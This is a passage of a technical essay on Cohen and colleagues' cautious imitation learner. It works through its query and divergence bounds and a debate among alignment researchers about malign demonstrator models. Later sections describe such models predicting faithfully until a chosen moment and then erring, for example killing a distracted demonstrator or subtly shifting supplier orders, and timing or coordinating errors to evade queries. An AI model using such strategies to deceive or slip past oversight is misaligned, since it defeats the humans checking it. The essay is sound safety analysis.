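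| Probabilities of yes for client 2 | Weight relative to the correct model | Probability of no, yes, no, yes | In the top set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1, 1/3, 1 (correct) | 1 | 0.222 | yes |
| 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.444 | yes |
| 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.111 | yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.148 | yes |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.296 | yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.074 | no |

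(For the fourth model, the paper prints 1/3 as the second probability, but only 2/3 fits the 0.148 beside it.)

The demonstrator would make this recommendation with probability 0.222. The imitator makes it by itself with half that probability, 0.111, because of a model with about one four-millionth of the correct model's weight. If α were 10⁻¹⁵, the model in the last row would enter the top set and lower the imitator's probability to 0.074.

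Only three other recommendations have a minimum above 0, because the correct model rules out a "no" on the second or fourth feature. The four minimums are 2/27, 3/27, 2/27 and 3/27, which add up to 10/27, so θ is 17/27, or 63 per cent. An ordinary Bayesian would already have been almost certain of client 2's preferences, but the imitator still sent most of this client's requests to the demonstrator.

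The simulation was an easy test. The correct model was in the collection by design. If all the models had equal prior weight, w was about two in a million and α was nearly 200 million times smaller. Designers who don't know w can't be as confident that they have set α far enough below it. Cohen and colleagues also don't report how many clients an averaging imitator would have lost. Most importantly, the requests came at random and the demonstrator's answers depended only on which client was asking, so a poor recommendation affected what the imitator saw next only if a client quit. The simulation therefore shows how the query rule works but hardly tests it against compounding error.

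## What the deviation bounds prove and how large they are

Cohen and colleagues proved five main theorems about this imitator. One limits how much it queries, another limits the chance that the correct model ever leaves the top set, and the other three limit how far the imitator departs from the demonstrator. A limit on querying means little without a limit on departure, and vice versa, because an imitator could satisfy any query limit by never querying, or match the demonstrator perfectly by always querying.

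Most of the limits are far too large to use in practice. The exception concerns events that the demonstrator would never cause.

### Keeping the correct model in the top set

The other guarantees of closeness all need the correct model to be in the top set, because only then does taking the minimum keep the imitator's probabilities at or below the demonstrator's. If w is the prior weight of the correct model and α is the caution threshold, then

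P(the correct model is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w.

This covers a run that never ends. The proof tracks 1 divided by the correct model's posterior weight. At the fork, model A gave left a probability of 0.9 and model B gave it 0.6. Suppose A is correct and the two models start with equal weight, so the number starts at 2. If the demonstrator goes left, A's weight rises to 0.6 and the number falls to 1.67. If she goes right, A's weight falls to 0.2 and the number rises to 5. The average is 0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 5 = 2, the same as before. Whatever the models predict, the average after an update is never higher than the number before it. The imitator doesn't update on its own actions, so they don't change the number.

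A gambler who plays a fair game and can't borrow is in the same position. If he starts with £2, his chance of ever holding £100 is at most 2 in 100, because otherwise he would profit on average. For the correct model's weight to fall to α, the tracked number has to rise from 1/w to 1/α, which has a chance of at most α/w. A model whose weight is above α is always in the top set, because the rule compares its weight with α times a sum that can't exceed 1.

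In the travel agency simulation, w was 1/531,441 if all the models started with equal weight, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. The chance of ever losing the correct model was then at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 190 million.

### Why the query bound has a cube

Let θ_t be the query probability at step t, |A| the number of available actions, and E[…] an average over runs. The query bound is

E[θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …] ≤ s, where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

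The sum on the left covers all time. Since it is finite, the query probability must approach 0.

The cube comes from how slowly the imitator learns about small disagreements. Suppose the correct model assigns probability 0.5 to left and the only rival assigns it 0.5 + θ. The imitator queries with probability θ. Each answer raises the log odds in favour of the correct model by only about 2θ² on average, because the two models make similar predictions. The imitator therefore gains about 2θ³ of evidence per step, and it needs a fixed amount to drop the rival. With equal starting weights and α = 0.01, that amount is ln 99, or about 4.6.

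| Disagreement (θ) | Evidence per answer | Queries needed | Steps needed | Sum of θ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 21 | 69 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 225 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.00020 | 23,000 | 2.3 million | 2.3 |

The number of queries rises about a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, but the sum of cubes hardly changes.

The general proof starts with a mixture of only the n heaviest models. Cohen and colleagues show that if the predictor sees every outcome, the squared errors of this mixture's predictions add up to at most 6/w + 3 on average. The corresponding limit for a mixture of all the models is logarithmic in 1/w. The limit for the n heaviest is larger because which models are heaviest changes as evidence arrives.

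Cohen and colleagues then bound the errors of the individual models in the top set. Each model may have as little as a fraction α of the mixture's weight, so its error can be of order 1/α times the mixture's, or 1/α² after squaring. The top set can contain up to 1/α models, which adds a third factor of 1/α. The factor |A| appears because the disagreement θ may be spread over all the actions, which makes the squared errors smaller for the same θ. The imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability θ, so the bound is on the sum of θ³ instead of θ². They call their proof "fairly circuitous" and don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

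The query bound doesn't limit the total number of queries. If θ_t were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all time, but the expected number of queries would grow like 2√t for ever. Over the first t steps, the bound implies that the expected number of queries is at most

s^(1/3) × t^(2/3).

(A sketch of one proof in the paper gives the growth as t², but the full proof uses t^(2/3).)

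The convergence theorem follows almost immediately. While the correct model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for each action is at most the demonstrator's, and the shortfalls add up to the query probability θ. At the fork with A correct, the shortfall is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for left and 0 for right, so θ is 0.3. If α < w and the correct model never leaves the top set, the cubes of the total shortfall therefore add up to at most s/(1 − α/w) on average. As the imitator stops querying, its own action probabilities approach the demonstrator's.

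### From single actions to whole histories

The remaining two theorems compare whole histories, and both require the environment and the demonstrator to be fair. An environment is fair if the next observation depends on which actions were taken but not on who chose them. A client who accepts a restaurant from the travel agent but rejects the same restaurant from a program makes the environment unfair. Cohen and colleagues see little point in imitation if the same actions have different effects depending on who chose them. A demonstrator is fair if her choices don't depend on which earlier actions were hers. She would be unfair if she became less attentive after a long stretch without queries.

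Let d be the demonstrator's probability for some action and i the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it. The imitator takes the action by itself with probability i, and the demonstrator chooses it in answer to a query with probability θ × d. While the correct model is in the top set, i is at most d, so

i + θd ≤ (1 + θ)d.

When A is correct, the car goes right at the fork with probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, which is exactly 1.3 times the demonstrator's 0.1.

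To compare whole histories, we multiply over the steps. In a fair environment, the observations contribute the same factors whoever is acting. As long as the correct model stays in the top set, the probability of a history h under the imitator therefore satisfies

P_imitator(h) ≤ (1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)…(1 + θ_t) × P_demonstrator(h).

If the demonstrator would never produce a history, its probability on the right side of the bound is 0, whatever factor multiplies it. The imitator can cause an event that is impossible under the demonstrator only if the correct model leaves the top set, and the chance of that is at most α/w. This limit doesn't depend on the number of actions, the length of the run or the amount of querying. In the simulation, a client who always wanted a Michelin star had at most a 1 in 190 million chance of ever receiving a recommendation without one.

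This guarantee applies only to events whose probability is exactly 0. A human demonstrator might press the wrong key once in a million steps, and then the factors of 1 + θ matter. For any other event, the full limit on the imitator's probability is α/w plus the limit that applies while the correct model is in the top set. So in the simulation, no theorem could show that a possible event has a probability below 5.3 × 10⁻⁹ under the imitator, however rare it is under the demonstrator.

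### The divergence between two ways a run could go

The fourth theorem limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the histories that the imitator produces and those that the demonstrator would have produced. For two distributions P and Q over histories, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) ln(P(h)/Q(h)),

where the sum is over all histories h. Here P is the imitator's distribution and Q the demonstrator's. The order matters. If the imitator could produce a history that the demonstrator never would, the divergence would be infinite. A history that only the demonstrator would produce adds nothing to the sum. A finite divergence therefore rules out events that only the imitator would cause, but the imitator may still fail to do some things that she would do.

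No action is more than 1 + θ times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, so each step adds at most ln(1 + θ), which is at most θ. Adding up θ over t steps gives the expected number of queries, which is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3). After small corrections for assuming that the correct model stays in the top set, the theorem is

KL over t steps ≤ s^(1/3) × t^(2/3)/(1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

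The average divergence per step shrinks to 0 as t grows, but the bound on the total divergence keeps growing. Two distributions can be very similar at each step and still become easy to tell apart after a million steps. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a long run will unfold as it would have under the demonstrator.

Using θ as the limit for each step is also pessimistic. At the fork, θ is 0.3, but the actual divergence is 0.005 if A is correct and 0.07 if B is.

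Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found another use for the imitator's low probabilities. Developers often train a language model by reinforcement learning while limiting its KL divergence from a base policy, a model that only predicts what people would write. If the base policy is an ordinary Bayesian mixture, it gives some probability to actions that people would never take, because it can't rule them out in new situations. Reinforcement learning can then favour those actions with little increase in divergence. If the base policy is the cautious imitator, its probability for every action is at most the demonstrator's, so any limit on an agent's divergence from the imitator also applies to its divergence from the demonstrator.

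However, the cautious imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and then every agent that always acts diverges from it. At the fork they add up to 0.7, so the smallest possible divergence is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. An agent with a divergence limit below that would have to ask for help instead of choosing. The 2024 paper relies on the original query bound as evidence that such refusals become rare, and does not improve on its rate.

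### Keeping unlikely events unlikely

The fifth theorem covers events that are possible but improbable under the demonstrator. Let B be an event in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator chose every action. Let P be the probability, with the imitator running, that B happens and the correct model stays in the top set throughout.

If the imitator queried equally often in every run, we could multiply p by a fixed factor to limit P. But the query bound is only an average, and B might happen only in runs with unusually prolonged querying. If B happens in one run in a thousand, the sum of θ³ in those runs could be a thousand times the overall average. Cohen and colleagues allow for this by replacing s with s/P, which leads to

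P × exp(−(t²s/P)^(1/3)) ≤ p.

P appears on both sides of the calculation, so they solve for it approximately. The published theorem is

P ≤ t²s / [ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3)]³.

As p approaches 0, the limit on P does too, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³. Squaring a tiny p doubles ln(1/p), which makes the limit only about eight times smaller. Even if t²s were just 1,000, the inequality would limit P to less than 1 only if p were below e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045. To limit P to 1 per cent, p would have to be below 7 × 10⁻²³.

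In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how many queries an imitator would need to keep the probability of a catastrophe within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's. He expected the number to grow at least as fast as 1/ε. The fifth theorem doesn't give such a fixed factor, however many queries the imitator makes.

### The bounds for the simulated travel agency

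The paper leaves its bounds in symbols, but we can put the simulation's numbers into them. There were 17 actions, namely the 16 possible recommendations and doing nothing. With equal prior weights and α = 10⁻¹⁴,

s = 17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

The simulation had 32,768 steps and θ³ is never more than 1, so the sum of the cubes could not have exceeded 32,768. The imitator made about 487 queries per run, and θ³ is never more than θ, so we estimate that the sum averaged 487 or less. The query bound is therefore more than 10⁴⁷ times too large for this task. It is informative only for runs longer than 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

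The theorem limits the KL divergence to about 6 × 10¹⁹ for 32,768 steps. Even without the theorem, each step adds at most ln 2, which gives a much lower limit of about 23,000 for the whole run. The observed queries give a lower estimate of 487, but this is available only after running the imitator, while the theorem is meant to give a guarantee in advance.

The fifth theorem's inequality limits P to less than 1 only if p is below exp(−s^(1/3) × t^(2/3)). Since θ is at most 1, each factor 1 + θ is at most 2, which also gives the simpler limit that P is at most 2^t × p. The table shows how improbable an event has to be under the demonstrator before each method limits P to less than 1.

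| Steps (t) | Simple factor 2^t: p must be below | Fifth theorem: p must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10^(−2.6 × 10¹⁶) |
| 10 | 0.001 | 10^(−1.2 × 10¹⁷) |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 10^(−5.6 × 10¹⁷) |
| 32,768 | 10⁻⁹⁸⁶⁴ | 10^(−2.7 × 10¹⁹) |

The simple factor can be useful in a very short run. If an event has a probability of one in a billion under the demonstrator, then P is at most about one in a million over 10 steps and one in a thousand over 20. At 30 steps, the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer constrains P. The fifth theorem doesn't improve on the simple factor until about 6.5 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

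A better query bound alone wouldn't solve this. If the query probabilities in every run added up to at most 487, the product of the factors 1 + θ would be at most e⁴⁸⁷, or about 10²¹¹, which is still too large to give a useful bound for a one-in-a-billion event.

The factor 1 + θ is often too large. If θ is 1, the demonstrator chooses the action, so each action has exactly the probability she gives it, yet the formula allows that probability to double. The probability can nearly double only when θ is close to 1 and the demonstrator rarely takes the action, because the imitator's own probability for any action is at most 1 − θ. A proof that used this fact could give tighter bounds, at least for events that consist mostly of common actions.

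The size of these bounds is no evidence that the imitator behaves badly. No client quit in any of the 20 simulated runs. The theorems establish that, in an environment that never restarts, the rate of querying can fall toward zero while the imitator's choices approach the demonstrator's. A designer can't use them to work out how many queries to plan for, or how much the probability of a particular accident might rise.

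### Choosing α without knowing w

To use the imitator, a designer has to choose α. If the acceptable chance of losing the correct model is δ, then α must be no more than δ × w. When α is w or more, the limit α/w is at least 1 and the guarantee is empty. Setting α = δw in the query bound gives approximately

24|A| / (δ³w⁴).

This is the "quartic" dependence on 1/w that Cohen and colleagues list as a weakness. For a fixed δ, halving w multiplies the bound by 16. In the simulation, α could rise to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ if we accepted a 1 per cent chance of losing the correct model, but the query bound would still be about 3 × 10³¹.

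The query bound is much larger for a realistic demonstrator. Under the prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit of program length, a correct program of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters of text) would give a w of around 10⁻³⁰¹. With 17 actions and δ = 0.01, the query bound would be around 10¹²¹³. A complete model of a person would almost certainly be longer than 1,000 bits, which would make the bound even larger.

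A designer who doesn't know w might choose a tiny α. This adds few queries when the data can easily separate the models. In the simulation, making α ten times smaller should add only about ten queries per client, although it multiplies the query bound by 1,000.

In some cases, however, the imitator does need to query many times. Christiano described one that resembles the earlier example with 1,000 deterministic models. It has N equally weighted models and N decisions. At each decision, a different model predicts an action that none of the others predict. At one of these decisions, that model is the correct one, and following any of the others would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell which decision that is, so it has to query about N times, which is 1/w. Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case and added that the bound he had proved was worse.

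So in the worst case the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to 1/w, while the published bound grows as 1/w⁴. In the example with 1,000 models, the sum of θ³ was 999, but the bound with two actions and α = 0.0001 is about 5 × 10¹⁶.

Cohen's post invited help tightening the bounds. In the replies, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for deterministic demonstrators that needs far fewer queries if harmful models have little prior weight compared with the correct one. Christiano expected the rule to extend to random demonstrators with more queries, but neither of them gave a proof.

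Later papers obtain other rates by changing the problem. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the number of queries over repeated rounds of a fixed length. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the query rate approach 0 without assuming that every mistake is recoverable, but they aim to avoid catastrophe rather than match the demonstrator's whole distribution of histories. Neither result lowers the exponent in the 2022 query bound.

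All five theorems also require realizability, meaning that the correct model is in the collection. If it isn't, w is 0 and the bounds are infinite. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator would still keep bad events unlikely if the best approximation to the demonstrator did, but they don't prove this.

### Pre-training to raise w

Cohen and colleagues suggest reducing the dependence on w by starting with N queries in a row and treating the resulting posterior as a new prior. The theorems then apply from that point on, with the correct model's posterior weight replacing w.

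This works well if many models fail early. Suppose that, at each of the first steps, models with half the remaining weight confidently predict the wrong action. The correct model's weight then nearly doubles with each answer. In a collection of 531,441 equally weighted models, 18 answers would raise that weight to about 1/2. With 17 actions and a 1 per cent chance of losing the correct model, the query bound would fall from 3 × 10³¹ to about 8 × 10⁹, which is still far too large to plan with.

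Pre-training works badly if each query rules out only one wrong model. In the example with 1,000 models, 500 initial queries would only raise the correct model's weight from 1/1,000 to 1/500. And if the wrong models all agree with the demonstrator for the first N steps, pre-training on those steps doesn't change the models' relative weights, however large N is.

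## Can a malign demonstrator model exploit the query rule?

Bayes' rule can't distinguish between two demonstrator models that have made the same predictions so far, even if one will be badly wrong tomorrow. An ordinary wrong model makes errors at times unrelated to their consequences, whereas a malign model predicts correctly until a chosen moment, then predicts wrongly to cause some outcome.

A model can do this if the program that computes it contains an agent. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a model that simulates an alien civilisation. The aliens realise that they are in a simulation and predict well, so Bayesian updating favours their model. Later they predict whatever action would serve their own ends, and the imitator might carry it out. Researchers call such an agent a mesa-optimiser, and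 keeping it from steering the system that contains it is part of the inner alignment problem. Cohen claimed only a theoretical solution to that problem, for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

### Any model in the top set can block an action

Suppose the car approaches a bridge. The correct model gives "stay on the road" a probability of 1, and a malign model gives "drive off the bridge" a probability of 1. The malign model has all but a millionth of the weight.

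With a caution threshold α of 10⁻⁷, both models are in the top set. The lowest probability they give each action is 0, so the imitator is certain to query the demonstrator. She stays on the road, which the malign model gave a probability of 0, so that model's weight drops to 0 and never recovers. Like any model in the top set, the malign model could only lower the probability that the imitator takes a given action by itself, even though its weight was enormous.

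Any model in the top set can block the bridge by giving that action a probability of 0, even if the model is wrong about everything else. A malign model in the top set can therefore block a harmless action and make the imitator query the demonstrator. It can do this only until she takes the blocked action.

A malign model can somewhat increase the risk of an accident that the demonstrator herself sometimes causes. Suppose she drives off the bridge once in 1,000 approaches, and the malign model gives that action a probability of 1. The imitator drives off by itself with probability 0.001 and queries with probability 0.999. The total risk at that approach is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001, or almost 0.002, which is about double her own. But 99.8 per cent of the time, the imitator queries and she does not drive off, which eliminates the malign model. A thousand such models, each acting at a different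 approach, would together add about one accident.

### Small shifts in what the demonstrator already does

An agent inside a malign model might understand that an outright error would only trigger a query. Cohen writes that it could still try to lower the probability of an action it dislikes, so that another of the demonstrator's usual actions becomes more common.

Suppose the demonstrator splits her orders evenly and at random between two suppliers, L and R. The correct model gives each a probability of 0.5, while a malign model gives L 0.3 and R 0.7. The lower probabilities are 0.3 for L and 0.5 for R, which leaves a query probability θ of 0.2. When queried, the demonstrator chooses each supplier half the time, so the imitator orders from L with probability 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 and from R with probability 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The shift comes entirely from the malign model's lower probability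 for L. Its 0.7 for R has no effect because the correct model's 0.5 is lower.

Each answer lowers the malign model's log odds against the correct model by an average of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7), or about 0.087. If the two models start with equal weight and α is 10⁻⁶, the malign model drops out once its log odds have fallen by ln(10⁶), or about 13.8. This takes about 158 queries, or roughly 800 steps. By then, R has received about 80 more orders than it would have from the demonstrator.

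A smaller shift does more in total, as the table shows.

| Malign model's probability for R | Actual probability of R | Queries before it drops out | Steps | Extra orders for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 158 | 800 | 80 |
| 0.52 | 0.51 | 17,000 | 860,000 | 8,600 |

The imitator learns slowly about small disagreements, so a malign model with a small shift of size x lasts about 6.9/x³ steps and diverts about 3.5/x² orders. The demonstrator could easily spot the third shift in the accounts, since 8,600 extra orders is about 18 standard deviations for 860,000 fair choices. The imitator can't detect the shift this way because it doesn't treat its own actions as evidence.

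The query rule limits a patient malign model's influence to actions that the demonstrator takes anyway, but doesn't eliminate it. The remaining influence matters most when the harm comes from a total, such as the amount of money one supplier receives, rather than from any single action.

### When the correct model is outside the top set

The protection fails if the correct model isn't in the top set. Another commenter, Koen Holtman, constructed an example with 10¹⁰ models of equal prior weight, one of which is correct. Each of the others contains an agent that has its own goal and predicts the world accurately. These agents know that the demonstrator has a big hammer and will smash the machine if it misbehaves, so they predict exactly what she would do until she is distracted enough for the machine to kill her with a single action. At that moment, they all predict that action, because her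 death benefits every one of them despite their different goals.

Holtman set α to 10⁻⁴. With equal weights, the top set holds 1/α = 10⁴ models. How the imitator breaks ties determines which models are included, and the chance that the correct model is among them is 10⁴/10¹⁰, or one in a million. If the correct model is left out, every model in the top set predicts the killing with certainty, so the query probability is 0 and the imitator kills the demonstrator without querying.

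This example is consistent with the theorems. The chance of losing the correct model is at most α/w, where w is that model's prior weight. Here α/w is a million, so the bound guarantees nothing. If α is below 10⁻¹⁰, all the models are in the top set, and the example fails because the correct model blocks the killing and a single query eliminates all the malign models.

Holtman accepted this but pointed out that a designer might choose a larger α to reduce querying. The prior would then have to favour the correct model over the malign ones. He doubted that a prior based on program length would do so, because many goals take fewer bits to write down than the demonstrator's own.

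Cohen replied that malign models lose their weight once they err. In Holtman's example that is too late, because the demonstrator is already dead and every later query returns no action. Models that predict anything else gradually lose their weight, and the imitator ends up doing nothing. The convergence theorem doesn't strictly apply, since it requires α to be less than w, but the example does show a weakness in comparing actions one step at a time. An imitator that does nothing matches a dead demonstrator perfectly, and only a comparison of whole histories would count her death as a difference.

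Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", suggested that malign models might cooperate to create this situation. They would all copy the correct model until it dropped out of the top set, and then err together. Cohen answered that this would never happen if α were low enough, and would happen quickly if α were too high.

Bayes' rule supports his answer. If a malign model makes exactly the same predictions as the correct one, each of the demonstrator's answers multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Waiting tends to help the correct model, because other models fail in the meantime. A malign model can overtake the correct one only if it makes different predictions and the demonstrator's answers happen to favor them, and the bound α/w already covers that risk. The danger in Hubinger's scenario therefore comes from the malign models' prior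 weights.

### How many queries malign models can cause

Lowering α keeps the correct model in the top set, but it also lets in more malign models that can each trigger queries. The table assumes that Holtman's 10¹⁰ equally weighted models are all deterministic, so one wrong prediction eliminates a model whenever the demonstrator answers.

| When the malign models err | α = 10⁻⁴ | α = 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
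| All at the same step | wrong action, almost certainly without a query | no wrong action, 1 query |
| Each at a different step | no wrong action, on the order of 10⁴ queries | no wrong action, about 10¹⁰ queries |

If the malign models err one at a time, the higher threshold works well, because thousands of other models in the top set still block each wrong action. Christiano's difficult case, in which the number of queries grows in proportion to 1/w, combines both rows. The designer needs the lower threshold only for the one decision at which all the malign models err together, but it causes extra queries at all the others.

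Cohen thought 1/w exaggerated the problem because, once the ordinary wrong models had failed, the number of further queries would depend on how much the malign models together outweighed the correct one.

Christiano replied that this ratio could be enormous. If models are a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective malign one, a difference of one part in ten billion. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, those 100 bits give a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. At one query per second, 2¹⁰⁰ queries would take about 4 × 10²² years.

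Cohen objected that the number of queries depends on the number of malign models, not their weight. One query is enough to stop a single malign model, even if it has n times the weight of the correct model. Christiano answered that if the shortest malign model is 100 bits shorter than the correct model, there should be around 2¹⁰⁰ malign models shorter than the correct one, because the spare bits can be filled in many ways.

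These variants cause extra queries only if they err at different times. If they differ only in meaningless bits, they all err together and one query eliminates them all. But 30 bits are enough to specify any one of the first billion steps. A malign program that is 30 bits shorter than the correct model therefore has a variant for each of those steps, and every variant weighs at least as much as the correct model. The imitator would query at every one of those steps, which would be safe but wouldn't save the demonstrator any work.

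### Kosoy's rule for deterministic demonstrators

Kosoy sketches a different query rule that makes the dependence on this ratio explicit. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and all the models are deterministic. The designer knows that the correct model's prior weight is at least w (Kosoy's δ) and that the malign models' total prior weight is at most m (Kosoy's ε). The imitator starts by discarding every model with a prior weight below w.

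At each step, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving models that predict action 0, and let p₁ be the same total for action 1. The imitator then follows three rules:

- If p₀ > p₁ + m, or if no surviving model predicts 1, it takes action 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + m, or if no surviving model predicts 0, it takes action 1.
- Otherwise, it queries the demonstrator and eliminates the models that predicted her action wrongly.

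If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than m, it would still exceed p₁ after removing every malign model that predicted action 0, so the malign models alone can't determine which action is chosen. Kosoy assumes that an imitator with no malign models in its collection would be safe, so action 0 must be safe too.

The number of queries can be bounded in two stages. Let S = p₀ + p₁ be the total weight of the surviving models. The imitator queries only when p₀ and p₁ differ by at most m, so the heavier side weighs at most (S + m)/2. The demonstrator's answer eliminates one side, so the remaining total is also at most (S + m)/2. S − m therefore at least halves with each query. Since S starts at no more than 1, it falls to 2m or less after about log₂(1/m) queries.

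Each later query still eliminates at least one model, because the imitator queries only if both actions have supporters. Every surviving model has a weight of at least w, so at most 2m/w of them can remain when S is 2m. The total number of queries is therefore at most about

log₂(1/m) + 2m/w.

If w is one in a million and m is one in ten thousand, the first stage takes up to 14 queries and the second up to 200, whereas a bound of 1/w would allow a million. If m is less than w, the imitator discards every malign model at the start. But if m is 2¹⁰⁰ times w, Kosoy's rule may need around 2¹⁰¹ queries, so it doesn't resolve Christiano's objection about the ratio.

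Unlike the minimum rule, Kosoy's rule also lets the imitator take an action that the correct model doesn't support, as long as enough harmless models do. Kosoy wanted a formal justification for treating such actions as safe, and noted in another comment that a sequence of actions could be dangerous even if each came from a different harmless model. The minimum rule avoids this problem because it blocks any step to which the correct model assigns zero probability.

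Christiano agreed that the sketch settled the number of queries for deterministic demonstrators. For random ones, he expected the number to grow as (m/w)², since malign models could make small shifts in probability. If m/w is 100, that is on the order of 10,000 queries. Cohen was less sure that the sketch would extend easily to random demonstrators. With these, the probability of an error at each step can shrink towards 0 while the sum of those probabilities over all steps still grows without limit.

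### Is the correct model simpler than the malign ones?

Cohen's best guess was that malign models are longer than the correct one. A malign model has to predict what the demonstrator would do and then determine when to depart from it. The part that predicts the demonstrator would be a correct model by itself, and he expected it to be shorter than the whole.

Christiano replied that part of a computation can take more bits to write down than the program that produces it. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π. Similarly, a short program could simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve, and those beings could work out a long and accurate model of the demonstrator. Christiano also thought that such beings might learn faster than the imitator, because they could replace its crude prior with a better one. He added that if Cohen were right, the imitator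 wouldn't need a special query rule to deal with malign models, because it could follow the simplest model that fitted the data. Cohen agreed that he mainly expected this, and said he worked on the problem in case he was wrong.

Kosoy at first thought that a very high ratio would mean we were probably living in a malign simulation ourselves, but later withdrew the argument because a model of the whole world must also specify where in it the imitator's data come from. Beings who want to interfere would look for places where interfering would benefit them, such as a powerful predictor about to influence an important decision. The description "a place worth attacking" might then be much shorter than the one an ordinary model would need to specify the location.

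Kosoy suggested changing the prior so that describing a location would barely lower any model's prior probability. The malign models would then lose this advantage. Christiano worried that attackers would find any remaining flaw in the prior, such as its choice of programming language. Kosoy thought many flaws would be harmless, because beings who evolved in universes that a flawed prior favours would tend to share the flaw and aim at the wrong targets.

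Cohen and Hutter (2025) returned to this dispute in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine*. They call the story Christiano set out in a 2016 essay the "Cartesian demon" argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be feeding him false experiences. In their reconstruction, intelligent beings broadcast data that match some important and exploitable world, in case a predictor is simulating them. If the data happen to match what the predictor has seen, it treats the beings as a plausible explanation for that data, and they can then insert well-timed mistakes.

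Cohen and Hutter reply that an honest model can use the same short description of the location. Suppose the beings choose at random from a distribution over important and exploitable worlds. In an honest model, the data could come directly from that distribution, without any beings who broadcast them. This model would explain equally well why the data come from such an important place, but would leave out the beings, their motives and their decision to broadcast. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it is simpler, and add that if the story with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives too.

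This answers the version of the argument that relies only on location. It doesn't settle whether the distribution has a shorter specification than a description of beings who would work it out, which is the point of Christiano's remark that parts can be longer than wholes. Cohen and Hutter argue that the honest model is shorter, but they don't calculate any program lengths. They acknowledge that Christiano considers his argument only possibly correct, and that they have struggled to clarify the disagreement over location in conversation with him.

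The paper opens with the more general argument that an imitator that took over and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitator, easy to tell apart from a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. The point about control is weaker than the point about extinction, because nobody has ever had the opportunity to take total control, so history is little evidence of what people would do with that opportunity. We can't infer from either point how much weight malign models have in a particular prior.

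### Would malign models err at different times?

If malign models outweigh the correct one, the number of queries depends on whether they spread out their errors. Cohen thought they had little reason to do so. Some moments offer much more influence than others, so many malign models would choose to err at the same ones, and a single query could then eliminate them all. Spreading out their errors would wear down the demonstrator's patience, but this would benefit all the malign models alike, including those that had contributed nothing, while the first to err would be eliminated.

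Christiano thought that competent malign models would, out of self-interest, avoid erring at moments many others would also choose. If a query is almost certain at the best moment and unlikely at a slightly worse one, a model does better to wait for the second. Suppose, for example, that we are willing to answer only a billion queries and there are two billion competent malign models. The average probability of a query across the two billion best moments to err is then at most 1/2, so at least one of those moments has a probability of 1/2 or less, and a malign model could choose it. The expected harm is therefore at least half of what an error at the two-billionth best moment would cause. Christiano noted that this argument wasn't fully formal.

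Cohen answered that the imitator decides whether to query only after seeing what the models in the top set predict. It queries if they disagree, so an error by one of them at any moment would trigger a query. An agent that understood this would have no good moment to err. It could try small shifts, or wait in the hope that the operators would eventually tire of queries and raise α.

Cohen and Christiano were describing different systems. The imitator in Cohen and colleagues' theorems has no query budget, and Cohen's reply is correct for it. A company that employs a demonstrator has a budget, and if the company stops answering queries when the budget runs out, Christiano's calculation becomes relevant. Cohen preferred to limit the share of steps that need a query rather than the total number of queries. Under that limit, a malign model that only delays its error could still count as a success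 if the delay were long enough.

Incentives also matter only for models that contain agents who think about them. A program can err at step 5,000 simply because it is coded to, without any incentive. Hubinger made a similar point after Cohen argued that malign models couldn't cooperate, because they never interact and any one of them could take advantage of the others' restraint. Cohen compared them to people waiting for fruit on public trees to ripen, where those who don't wait eat it first. Hubinger replied that the collection must include models that cooperate whether or not it is sensible. Cohen granted that we can write such models down, but expected the extra instructions to make them longer and so reduce their weight.

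Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that malign models might cooperate because their goals partly overlap. An agent with a 0.1 per cent chance of seizing control itself, and a 99.9 per cent chance of ending the experiment, might prefer to let another malign model take over. Cohen thought that most agents would value a world run by a random stranger almost as little as one run by us. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to measure how much weight cooperative models would have.

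### An agent inside a trained network

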